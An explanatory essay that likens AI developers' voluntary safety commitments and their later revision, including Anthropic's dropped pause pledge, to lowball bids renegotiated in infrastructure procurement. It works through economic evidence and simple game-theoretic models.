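# Voluntary AI safety commitments as low bids renegotiated later

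## What AI companies have promised, and to whom

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published promises about which dangerous abilities they will test for, what protections they will add if they find them, and, in some cases, when they will stop work. They have since changed or dropped many of these promises. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, committed in its safety policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version of the policy without that commitment, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

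Economists who study procurement through competitive bidding describe suppliers that win a contract with a low bid, expecting to renegotiate better terms once the buyer has no practical alternative. AI developers may have done something similar, offering safety terms that they expected to revise after others had come to depend on them. Or they may have promised in good faith and misjudged what keeping their promises would require, or made promises that were reasonable until circumstances changed. The explanation may differ from one promise to another, because the promises vary a good deal in form and in who could complain if a company broke one.

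### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its catalogue *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

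The commitments in a framework vary in strength. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change over time, counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Anthropic's policy has had "Required Safeguards", while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has described procedures that it "may utilize". Both count, but xAI's wording is weaker, so readers have less reason to rely on it.

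Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. As *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes them, these commit a developer to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying release or further development if it needs time to build them. The capability level that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt is called the threshold, and developers usually describe it in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that frameworks typically put no explicit number on the risk a developer will accept, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power.

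Suppose a developer called Larch commits in its framework to two precautions for any model that can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a known pathogen. Larch will release such a model only with safeguards that reliably stop users from getting that help, and will store it where criminals cannot steal it. Larch cannot test for this ability directly, since that would mean asking amateurs to make a pathogen, so it recruits forty volunteers for a harmless laboratory task with similar steps. Twenty have the model and the internet, and the other twenty have only the internet. Larch decides in advance to treat the model as having reached the threshold if the group with the model succeeds at twice the rate of the other group. It sets that mark low to leave a margin before the real danger. Nine volunteers succeed with the model and four without it, so Larch must treat the model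 as having reached the threshold.

Larch must now carry out the "then" part of its commitment. It adds a filter that blocks requests about pathogens. It also moves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to better-protected machines, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter. Then it hires outside specialists to try to get past the filter, and they succeed in three days. Under the framework, Larch has to delay the release, so it rebuilds the filter and calls the specialists in again. Six weeks later they try and fail, and Larch releases the model.

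Keeping the promise means that Larch earns nothing from the model for those six weeks, while a rival may release its own. Larch could have avoided the delay by deciding that the volunteers' task was too easy to count, by deciding that a filter that holds off experts for three days is good enough, or by rewriting the framework. Any of these decisions might have been right, since tests can be bad and a threshold written two years before the model existed may measure the wrong thing. An outsider who saw only the result would struggle to tell whether Larch had corrected a real flaw or just avoided the delay.

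The conditional form also helps explain why so many companies signed up. The Carnegie primer presents it as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever come, since the doubters can expect to do little beyond running the tests. By 2025 some companies were doing more than that. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers announced that year that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it, making it the first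 model OpenAI had placed at that level.

### Three kinds of promise

Besides publishing frameworks, developers have given pledges to governments, and they have promised specific resources or specific results by a date.

Governments are the direct audience for the pledges. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. Seventeen Chinese companies made pledges through an industry alliance that December. The newest pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September 2026. A government that accepts a pledge may put off making rules in the meantime. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major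 developers after the September agreement. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, the companies signed as calls for tighter guardrails were growing. The public therefore relies on such pledges indirectly. If a company fails to keep its pledge, citizens lose the promised conduct and perhaps also the law that would have required it.

Frameworks have a wider mix of readers. Regulators, auditors and the public consult them to find out what a developer has promised, as Zhu observes. Other developers consult them too, and many modelled their own on Anthropic's. Employees can see some of what outsiders cannot. Anthropic gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the policy, and under the February 2026 version it shares unredacted risk reports with staff who hold regular clearance. A researcher who chose an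 employer partly for its framework relies on the text more than most readers do. Customers that build products on a developer's model want protection against its misuse, but a promise to pause also means that the next model may arrive late.

Promises of resources or dates matter most to the people whose work depends on them. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. This was a promise to the company's own safety researchers as much as to anyone outside. Outsiders rarely see how a developer divides up its computing power, so the promise is hard for them to check even though it includes a figure and a deadline.

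Companies can also meet dated promises. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. The method was to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, based on the company's own comparison.

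Some promises fit more than one category. The Seoul pledge also had a deadline, as its signatories said they would have frameworks ready by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Investors read these promises too. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back for safety reasons. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan,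 2026). One market reaction is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that shareholders always want safety promises loosened. The episode also shows that a company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic had dropped its commitment in February, so it was no longer obliged to stop when it would rather not, but it could still choose to.

### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
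- September 2023: Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, first version
- December 2023: OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version
- May 2024: Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, first version
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- October 2024: Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0
- December 2024: pledges by seventeen Chinese companies
- February 2025: Meta, Frontier AI Framework
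- April 2025: OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2
- August 2025: xAI, Risk Management Framework
- September 2025: Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0
- February 2026: Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0
- September 2026: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, White House

### What "voluntary" means in practice

A company is free not to make these promises, and they remain voluntary once made. A developer writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied, and may change the terms without asking anyone. Pledges to governments differ somewhat because officials help write them.

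Williams and Freund write that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact from its reports. A third party does review each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments, and an independent reviewer examines a risk report in certain narrow circumstances. Anthropic defends these limits on the grounds that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Across the industry, Bengio and colleagues find few external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standardised audits. For many commitments, therefore, nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept them.

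Revision is common, and the frameworks provide for it. METR found that all twelve include a policy on updates, but only eight include conditions for halting development. Zhu, who collected every public version he could retrieve, found that seven of the twelve developers had issued at least two labelled versions by 2026. Anthropic had issued nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. He also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name. A revision can begin while a model is near a threshold. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical level.

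There is a good case for letting developers revise their commitments. Williams and Freund argue that frameworks have to evolve as capabilities and risks grow, and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early. A policy from 2023 that nobody could amend would probably be a poor guide to the models of 2026. But developers stand to gain from softer terms, and they can change the text without the agreement of the people who relied on it.

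Some jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, now impose legal duties covering companies' frameworks and how they revise them. Elsewhere, a company that breaks a promise mainly damages its reputation, which is roughly what "morally binding" means in the headlines about the September 2026 pledge. That prospect can still influence companies somewhat. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's old commitment made it riskier to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly regulators' attention. They also thought the company was unlikely to pause even before the change.

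## How low bids and later renegotiation work in procurement

A builder with a government contract needs the government's agreement to change the terms, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework alone. For about fifty years, economists have studied why governments agree so often and whether suppliers count on it when they bid.

### How a buyer comes to depend on its supplier

Governments use competitive bidding for roads and buildings largely because competition lowers prices. Currier (2025), in *Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure*, estimates that one additional bidder on a US state highway contract reduces the price by ten percent. Usually, each firm submits a sealed price for the same job, and the lowest price wins.

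In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed using auctions for natural monopolies too. These are services such as water supply, where one network costs less than two. Firms cannot easily compete for customers in these markets, but they can compete for the right to serve them, and Demsetz thought that such an auction might replace a regulator. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace much of the modern economics of contracts to the replies he received. In one of them, *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, Oliver Williamson (1976) argued that the scheme had far worse contractual problems than its supporters had acknowledged, and he illustrated them with the troubles of a cable television franchise in Oakland, California.

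The problems arise after the contract is awarded, when the buyer can no longer choose easily among several firms. The winner installs equipment and learns the site, while its rivals take other work. To replace the winner halfway through, the buyer has to hold a new auction, wait, and probably pay for some of the work twice. Economists call this dependence "lock-in", and they say that a supplier "holds up" the buyer when it uses lock-in to extract better terms.

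Lock-in matters more because contracts for complicated work never cover everything that could happen. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) reports that Boston's "Big Dig" highway project went through 12,000 changes to more than 150 design and construction contracts, which added $1.6 billion to the cost. Some gaps are nobody's fault, since engineers may not know what lies under a road until someone digs it up. Others are mistakes in the plans that an experienced contractor can spot before bidding. In both cases, the two sides have to agree on a price for work the auction did not cover, and the buyer can now negotiate with only one firm.

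Suppliers can be locked in as well. A company that has laid water pipes cannot take them elsewhere if a mayor running for re-election cuts the tariff. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) reports that such risks can add two to six percentage points to a utility's cost of capital, and that a five-point increase would require tariffs about 20% higher.

London Underground invited bids for a thirty-year contract to operate, maintain and renew its electricity network. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* concludes that the tender worked well and that the problems with Oakland's contract did not appear.

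### Two firms and one contract

Suppose two firms bid for a job. The job would cost Firm A 100 and Firm B, which is more efficient, 95. But once work is under way, A has an 80% chance of renegotiating to get another 20 from the buyer, while B has no chance of getting more.

Write *c* for a firm's true cost, *p* for its chance of a successful renegotiation and *r* for the amount it would gain. The lowest bid at which the firm breaks even on average is

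*b* = *c* − *pr*

For B this is 95, and for A it is 100 − (0.8 × 20), or 84. A therefore wins with a bid of 84. The buyer pays 104 four times out of five and 84 the fifth time, for an average of 100, although B would have done the same work for 95.

A makes no profit on average in this example. The buyer's extra 5 pays for the labour and materials that a less efficient firm uses, so nobody is better off. The buyer could also do worse, because A would bid as low as 84 only if it had to, for instance because a similar firm was bidding. If B were its only rival, A could bid 94 and still win, and the buyer would then expect to pay 110.

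The auction selects the higher-cost firm here because the firms differ in their ability to renegotiate. If B also had an 80% chance of extracting 20, it could bid 79 and win, and the buyer would pay 95 on average. A's costs are 5 higher than B's, so A wins only if its advantage in renegotiation is worth more than 5, which happens once its chance of extracting the 20 passes 25%. Guasch makes the same point about auctions for public services, arguing that if bidders expect to renegotiate, the winner may be the firm "most skilled at renegotiations" instead of the most efficient one.

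A firm may be better at renegotiating because it knows more than its rivals about errors in the plans, or because it has friends in government. *Corruption and concession renegotiations* (Guasch and Straub, 2009) found that firms in Latin America obtained more renegotiations in more corrupt countries. Financial weakness can also help. *Optimal Cost Overruns* (Herweg and Schwarz, 2017) summarises a model by Chang, Salmon and Saral in which a firm with little money can credibly threaten to go bankrupt, so the buyer pays it more to finish the job. In the laboratory, Chang and colleagues also found that participants who stood to gain more from renegotiation bid more aggressively.

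A's offer of 84 is a lowball bid, meaning that A made it to win the award and expects to improve its terms afterwards. A need not have lied, since it signed a contract at the price it offered and will do the work at a loss if the renegotiation fails. The bid is a lowball because of A's expectation, which the buyer cannot see.

### How often suppliers renegotiate

Guasch compiled data on more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession gives a private company the right to run a public service for a fixed period, typically 15 to 30 years. He counted a change as a renegotiation only if it was significant and the contract had not provided for it, which excludes scheduled tariff reviews.

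By that definition, companies and governments renegotiated 30% of the concessions. Excluding telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright, the share was 41.5%. It was 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation. The renegotiations came early, after 2.2 years on average. Operators alone asked for 61% of them, governments alone for 26%, and the two sides jointly for the rest.

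Renegotiation usually favored operators. Tariffs rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%, and in 69% the operator gained more time to make the investments it had promised. Renegotiation was rarer in electricity, affecting less than 10% of concessions. Guasch argues that this is because governments could often turn to another electricity provider if an operator threatened to leave. That is consistent with the idea that operators get their leverage from lock-in.

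Guasch found that, outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of the concessions governments awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8% of those they negotiated with a single company. This looks like direct evidence of lowballing, since a company with no rivals has no reason to underbid. Guasch adds that such a company can also secure generous terms at the outset, which leaves it less to ask for later.

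The two groups also differ by sector, however. By Guasch's count, 143 of the 184 concessions that governments negotiated directly were in energy, where renegotiation is rare, compared with only 95 of the 451 they awarded competitively. Some of the gap between 46% and 8% may therefore come from differences between sectors such as energy and water.

In *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2002) studied 307 transport and water concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, 162 of which had changed by 2000. After controlling for other features of the contract and the country, they found that competitive bidding had no significant effect on the chance that a company would initiate a renegotiation. They suggest that several effects may cancel out. An auction tends to pick an efficient company, which should have less need to renegotiate,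 but it also leaves that company with a thin margin and may reward strategic bidding.

They also found that companies demanded renegotiation less often than the wider data would suggest. Companies started only 53 of the 162 renegotiations, and all but four of those were in transport. In Brazil and Mexico, the government nearly always started the renegotiation, either alone or jointly with the company.

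Economic shocks explain part of the pattern. Companies were more likely to seek new terms in a recession, and renegotiations clustered around events such as the Mexican crisis of 1995 and Brazil's devaluation in 1999. Companies were also more likely to seek new terms under a price cap, which limits what an operator can charge and leaves it to absorb higher costs. Having a regulator in place made renegotiation less likely. These findings don't rule out lowballing, because a recession would be a good time to ask for help both for companies that bid too low on purpose and for honest companies in trouble.

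The concession data are therefore good evidence that renegotiation was common and usually favoured the operator, but much weaker evidence of what operators expected when they made their offers. Researchers have studied bidders' expectations using highway contracts, where they can compare each bid, item by item, with the work the contractor eventually did.

### What contractors do when they expect changes

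US highway agencies often buy roadworks by the unit. State engineers list the items in a project and estimate how much of each the job will need. Each contractor bids a unit price for every item. The agency multiplies these prices by the estimated quantities and awards the job to the firm with the lowest total. It then pays largely based on the quantities the contractor actually uses.

This lets a contractor profit from a mistake it finds in the estimates. It can charge more for items whose quantities will grow and less for items whose quantities will shrink, while keeping its total bid the same. Economists call this bid skewing. Bajari and colleagues give an example in which a contractor expects the job to need more asphalt and less sidewalk than the engineers estimated.

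| Item | Estimated quantity | Quantity the contractor expects | Plain price | Skewed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Total the agency compares** | | | **$715,250** | **$715,250** |
| **Total the contractor expects to receive** | | | **$813,250** | **$833,250** |

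The skewed bid is worth another $20,000 to the contractor without reducing its chance of winning. A firm that wanted to win more often could give up part of the $20,000 and submit a lower total. Skewing can therefore pay for a lowball bid, although a skewed bid isn't necessarily low overall.

Jung, Lamarche and colleagues (2019) looked for skewing in Vermont, using every construction project that the state's transport agency auctioned between May 2004 and December 2009. They had 846 bids on 312 projects, which contained 50,465 prices for individual items. They could not observe contractors' costs for each item, so they inferred them from the bids, assuming that each firm balanced its chance of winning against its profit if it won. They then compared markups on items whose quantities later grew with markups on the other items.

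Contractors' markups were 10–17% higher at the median on the items that grew, and they lowered their markups on items that stayed as planned. They seem to have had some idea of where the plans would change, since a firm that had only underestimated its costs would have no reason to price this way.

*Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* (Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft of the Vermont study, found that the quantity of one type of asphalt paving grew in 29% of the contracts that included it, while the quantity of a common steel guardrail never grew. Contractors and state engineers told the researchers that they knew these patterns well. Change orders, the formal amendments to a contract, affected 82% of the projects. On those projects, the average winner bid 2.3% below the engineers' estimate and was paid 5.6% above it.

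In California, by contrast, Bajari and colleagues found very little skewing in 414 paving contracts from 1999 and 2000, which drew 1,938 bids from 271 firms. A contractor that expected an item to overrun by 10% raised that item's price by about a quarter of one percent.

Bajari and colleagues' larger finding is that, for certain kinds of change, bids went up by about two dollars for each dollar of expected payment. If a contractor expects an extra dollar of profit from changes, competition should force it to bid a dollar less. They therefore concluded that these changes were costing contractors more than they brought in, even after allowing for the extra labour and materials. Crews have to stop and reorganise, deliveries arrive at the wrong time, and the two sides argue over who should pay. They call the costs of this disruption and arguing adaptation costs. In the published version, Bajari,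 Houghton and Tadelis (2014) put them at 7.5–14% of the winning bid.

California's contractors appear to have foreseen renegotiation and bid higher because of it. Local rules may explain some of the contrast with Vermont. California's transport department can reject a bid with badly unbalanced prices, and it can reopen an item's price if the quantity turns out more than 25% away from the estimate, so a contractor there has less to gain from an unbalanced bid. The Vermont market was also small, with two firms winning a third of the projects.

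The studies' methods differ too. Bajari and colleagues assumed that contractors knew the final quantities in advance, whereas Jung and colleagues assumed that contractors judged the odds from past projects. The Vermont markups come from a selected group of similar road projects, so they may not hold for bridges or larger markets. The studies suggest that firms anticipate renegotiation when they bid, but whether they bid low depends on whether they expect to profit from it.

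### Honest mistakes and unavoidable changes

A firm can also bid too low by accident. Suppose three firms could each do a job for 100, but they estimate the cost at 90, 100 and 110 and bid those amounts. The firm that bids 90 wins because it underestimated the cost. It discovers the mistake halfway through and asks for more money. This is the winner's curse. Even when the firms' estimates are right on average, an auction can select a winner whose estimate is too low.

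Firms that understand the winner's curse add a margin to protect themselves. Jung (2014), in *Three Essays on Contract Renegotiation*, cites experiments in which giving bidders more information about what they were bidding for reduced the curse. In Vermont, Jung found more change orders on projects where bidders had disagreed more about the price. Honest uncertainty would produce this pattern, because a job that is hard to price is probably hard to plan. But Jung also found evidence that the largest firms knew better than others which projects were likely to change. Honest uncertainty and the largest firms' better information may both play a part in the same market.

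Final prices alone do not show whether a low bidder planned to renegotiate or made an honest mistake. Guccio, Pignataro and Rizzo (2008) studied 9,888 Italian public works in *Adaptation Costs in Public Works Procurement in Italy*. Costs later rose by an average of 5% where the winning bid was within 2% of the authority's estimate, and by 11% where it was at least 10% below. Guccio and colleagues see this as a sign that low bidders recover their discounts later, but bidders who had made honest mistakes would also need to do so.

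The Italian figures also suggest that the buyers did not lose by accepting low bids. If the percentages apply to the winning bid, a contract won at 90 with a rise of 11% ends up at about 100, and one won at 99 with a rise of 5% at about 104. The low bidders got back much of their discount but were still slightly cheaper. The comparison is rough because the projects were different, but a misleadingly low bid can still be the best one available.

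Other contracts change without any trick by the builder, because the buyer wants something different or circumstances change. The Sydney Opera House cost 14.6 times its initial price, or 7.5 times after adjusting for inflation, and opened ten years late. Herweg and Schwarz attribute part of this to design changes, including replacing a fairly flat roof with the famous shells, which raised the cost of the roof by 65%.

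The number of formal renegotiations can mislead for another reason. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* compares public contracts with similar contracts between private companies and finds that the public ones are formally renegotiated more often, especially where political competition is stronger. The paper's explanation is that flexible contracts let the parties adapt without formal amendments, but political rivals make officials less willing to tolerate informal departures from the text. A contract may therefore have many amendments because it is strict and closely scrutinized, or none because it was loose enough not to need them.

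Like suppliers, politicians and planners may understate what a project will cost. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of very large projects, has argued that they do this knowingly to get their projects approved, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. His main argument is that cost forecasts for transport projects were too low far more often than too high and did not improve over several decades, whereas honest forecasters should err in both directions and learn from experience.

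There are two important objections to this. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have criticised Flyvbjerg for measuring overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build. The design is often still rough then, so the cost of features the buyer adds later counts as an overrun. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau have pointed out that selection can produce one-sided errors without any deception. Authorities tend to approve the projects that look cheapest, and these include many whose forecasters happened to guess too low. This is the winner's curse applied to projects instead of firms. Flyvbjerg's pattern is compatible with lying, but proving it would take evidence of what the forecasters believed.

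### When an overrun is the buyer's best option

Herweg and Schwarz show that a buyer may do best by ordering a simple design, knowing it will probably pay more for a better one later. In their model, the buyer cannot commit to refusing renegotiation, and suppliers know this. The key assumption is that suppliers' costs differ more for an elaborate design than for a simple one.

Suppose a city values a two-lane bridge at 60 and a three-lane bridge at 80. Firm C can build the two-lane bridge for 50 and the three-lane bridge for 60. Firm D can build them for 52 and 74. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount of the second-lowest bid, so it makes sense for each firm to bid the lowest price it could accept. After the award, the city and the winner switch designs if doing so creates a gain, which they split equally.

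If the city asks for two lanes, C can see that it will end up building three. The third lane is worth 20 to the city and costs C another 10, so adding it creates a gain of 10, of which C gets half. C can therefore bid 45, which is 5 below its cost of 50. D would spend 22 to add a lane worth 20, so it expects no switch and bids 52. C wins the contract at D's bid of 52. When the third lane is added, the city also pays C's extra cost of 10 and C's 5 of the gain, which brings the final price to 67.

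If the city asks for three lanes from the start, C bids 60. D expects to switch to two lanes after winning, which would save it 22 and leave the city 20 worse off. D's half of the net gain of 2 is 1, so it bids 73. C wins at D's bid of 73 and builds the bridge without renegotiating.

The city pays 67 for a contract with an overrun of 15, and 73 for the same bridge from the same firm with no overrun. The first contract costs less because C and D are close competitors on the simple bridge, so D's bid keeps the price down. On the three-lane bridge, D is so much more expensive that C can charge far more than its costs. Herweg and Schwarz call the first approach "constrained optimal", meaning that it is the best the city can do given that it cannot rule out renegotiation.

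Like Firm A in the earlier example, Firm C bid below its cost because it expected to renegotiate, and it later got a higher price. But C was also the cheapest builder. In Herweg and Schwarz's model, the most efficient firm always bids the lowest because it has the most to gain from a better design. Firm A, by contrast, won because it was good at extracting money, a skill unrelated to building. An outsider who saw only the low bid and the higher final price therefore could not tell whether the buyer had got a bad outcome or the best one available.

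Herweg and Schwarz acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that buyers choose simple designs for this reason, although buyers often add features during construction. Their main model also assumes that the parties can renegotiate without cost. If California's adaptation costs are typical, a design change could easily use up the 6 that the city saves in the example. And if talks are likely to fail, the city may be left with a two-lane bridge, so it may do better to order three lanes at the start.

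The city also expects to want the third lane, understands why C's bid is so low, and must agree to any price change. If it mistook 52 for the final price, it might cancel a school to pay for the bridge, or turn down another project that was better value than the bridge at 67.

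## Reading a safety commitment as a bid

A strict safety commitment appeals to people much as a low bid appeals to a buyer, but it offers low risk instead of a low price. Anyone who lives alongside a powerful AI model faces some risk that criminals will misuse it or that it will cause harm by itself. A developer that promises thorough tests and strong safeguards is offering to keep that risk small, and weakening the commitment later is like raising the price.

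### What a developer can win

A developer that makes a safety commitment gains benefits that are less clearly defined than the contract a construction firm wins. One is public trust. The commitments the White House obtained from companies in 2023 included a duty to earn that trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) places four of the eight commitments under that duty, including public reporting on models' capabilities and safety.

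Another benefit is attracting customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, described safety as a persuasive selling point for the businesses that buy Anthropic's models. A Salesforce manager told him that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn found that Claude was winning business largely because it did better at tasks such as coding. The safety that these customers valued was mostly resistance to misuse and leaks, so their purchases are weak evidence that a promise to pause development brings in revenue.

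The evidence on recruits is more limited. The State of AI, a news site, cites a *Wall Street Journal* interview with an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. Other employees may have joined for the same reason, but one interview cannot show how many.

Developers may also hope for lighter regulation, and the White House pledge of September 2026 came with a decision to stick to self-regulation. Yet a reputation for caution can have the opposite effect. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had already lost government business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology after it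 refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose. Those limits on use are separate from its safety framework, but they show that caution can hurt a developer with one audience while helping it with another.

In this comparison, a company renegotiates by revising the text of its commitment. Anthropic, for example, lists four versions of its policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. A new version need not be weaker, just as a change order on a road project does not always favour the contractor.

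### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between a safety commitment and a builder's bid is that nobody signs a contract for the commitment. A builder that abandons a job can expect a lawsuit, and the contract helps the court decide what the builder owed. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) assessed voluntary commitments against three conditions for accountability: outsiders can see what a company does, some body can require it to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. He judged that none of the three worked. He notes that no outside body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025. These are one analyst's ratings, and the laws in California and the European Union now provide some of the missing accountability.

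Another difference is that a highway agency picks one firm, while several developers can win trust with similar promises at the same time. By trusting those promises, the public may give up a more modest one from a developer that was franker about its costs, as well as a possible law.

A safety commitment also has many buyers, and they want different things. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was loosening some safeguards on its newest models after customers complained that the models refused too many requests. A biosecurity official might see the same change as a broken promise. Customers can switch suppliers and employees can resign, but none of them can bargain for everyone. A developer that renegotiates a commitment therefore faces less resistance than a contractor would from one agency that controls the whole payment.

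A developer also needs nobody's consent to revise its framework. Firm A, in the earlier example, had an 80% chance of getting its extra 20, whereas a developer can always change the text and is unsure only how people will react. Lock-in still matters, because a government that has put off legislation, or a customer that has built its products on one model, cannot respond quickly. But the public, unlike the city with the bridge, cannot refuse a revision that makes it worse off.

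The last difference is that a developer loses much more by pausing if its rivals carry on, whereas a contractor's asphalt costs about the same whether or not its rivals build good roads. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's main justification for dropping its commitment to pause was a collective action problem of this kind. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted from the new policy in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

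However, commitments can depend on rivals to different degrees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would slow the most advanced work only if the whole industry did. About a month later, the company announced that it was holding back.

### A model of promising and revising

Suppose a promise brings a developer a benefit *B*, consisting of whatever trust, customers, recruits and regulatory relief it wins. With probability *q*, the developer has to either keep or break the promise, for instance because a model reaches a threshold. It then loses *C* if it keeps the promise, mainly through delay and extra safeguards, or *K* if it breaks it, through lost trust, departing staff and legal penalties. *K* can also include the discomfort of leaders who dislike going back on their word.

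When the promise comes due, the developer keeps it only if *K* is at least as large as *C*. Either way it pays the smaller of the two costs, so it gains from making the promise if

*B* > *q* × min(*C*, *K*)

Suppose that for a developer called Alder, *B* is 30, *q* is 0.5, *C* is 100 and *K* is 20, and that Alder knows all four numbers. If the promise comes due, Alder will break it at a cost of 20, which averages out to 10. Alder is underbidding deliberately, because it expects to gain 20 from a promise it already plans to break. If it had to keep the promise, the average cost would be 50 and it would expect to lose 20, so it would not make the promise.

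A second developer, Beech, faces the same numbers but believes that keeping the promise will cost only 15. Breaking it would cost 20, so Beech sincerely intends to keep the promise and expects to gain 22.5. When the promise comes due, Beech discovers that keeping it would cost 100 and drops it.

A third developer, Cedar, really did face a cost of 15 at first, because its rivals had made similar promises and it would have lost few customers by delaying. When the rivals pushed ahead, Cedar's cost rose to 100, and it also dropped the promise.

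Outsiders see Alder, Beech and Cedar make the same promise and abandon it at the same point. Each collects 30, pays 20 and ends up 10 ahead. The developers differ in what they believed when they promised and in when the cost rose, but neither appears in a published framework.

A developer that knows the cost is 100 and would never break its word makes no promise, because it would expect to lose 20. Readers who compare frameworks will find Alder's more reassuring, so they may favour the developer most willing to back out, in much the same way that Firm A won its contract.

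Once *K* passes 60, Alder stops making the promise, because breaking it then costs more than 30 on average. If Alder has already made the promise, it keeps it only when *K* reaches 100. Beech still believes that the cost is 15, so it keeps making the promise at any *K* above 60 and loses heavily as a result. A penalty that deters deliberate underbidding can therefore fall mostly on honest developers.

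The model becomes more complicated when a developer's losses from keeping a promise depend on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers have made the same promise. Each loses 15 by keeping it if the other does too, 100 by keeping it if the other does not, and 20 by breaking it. Each will then keep the promise if it expects the other to, and break it otherwise. Both may end up breaking it, even though both would have preferred that both keep it. A developer can thus abandon a promise it wanted to keep because it no longer expects its rival to do the same.

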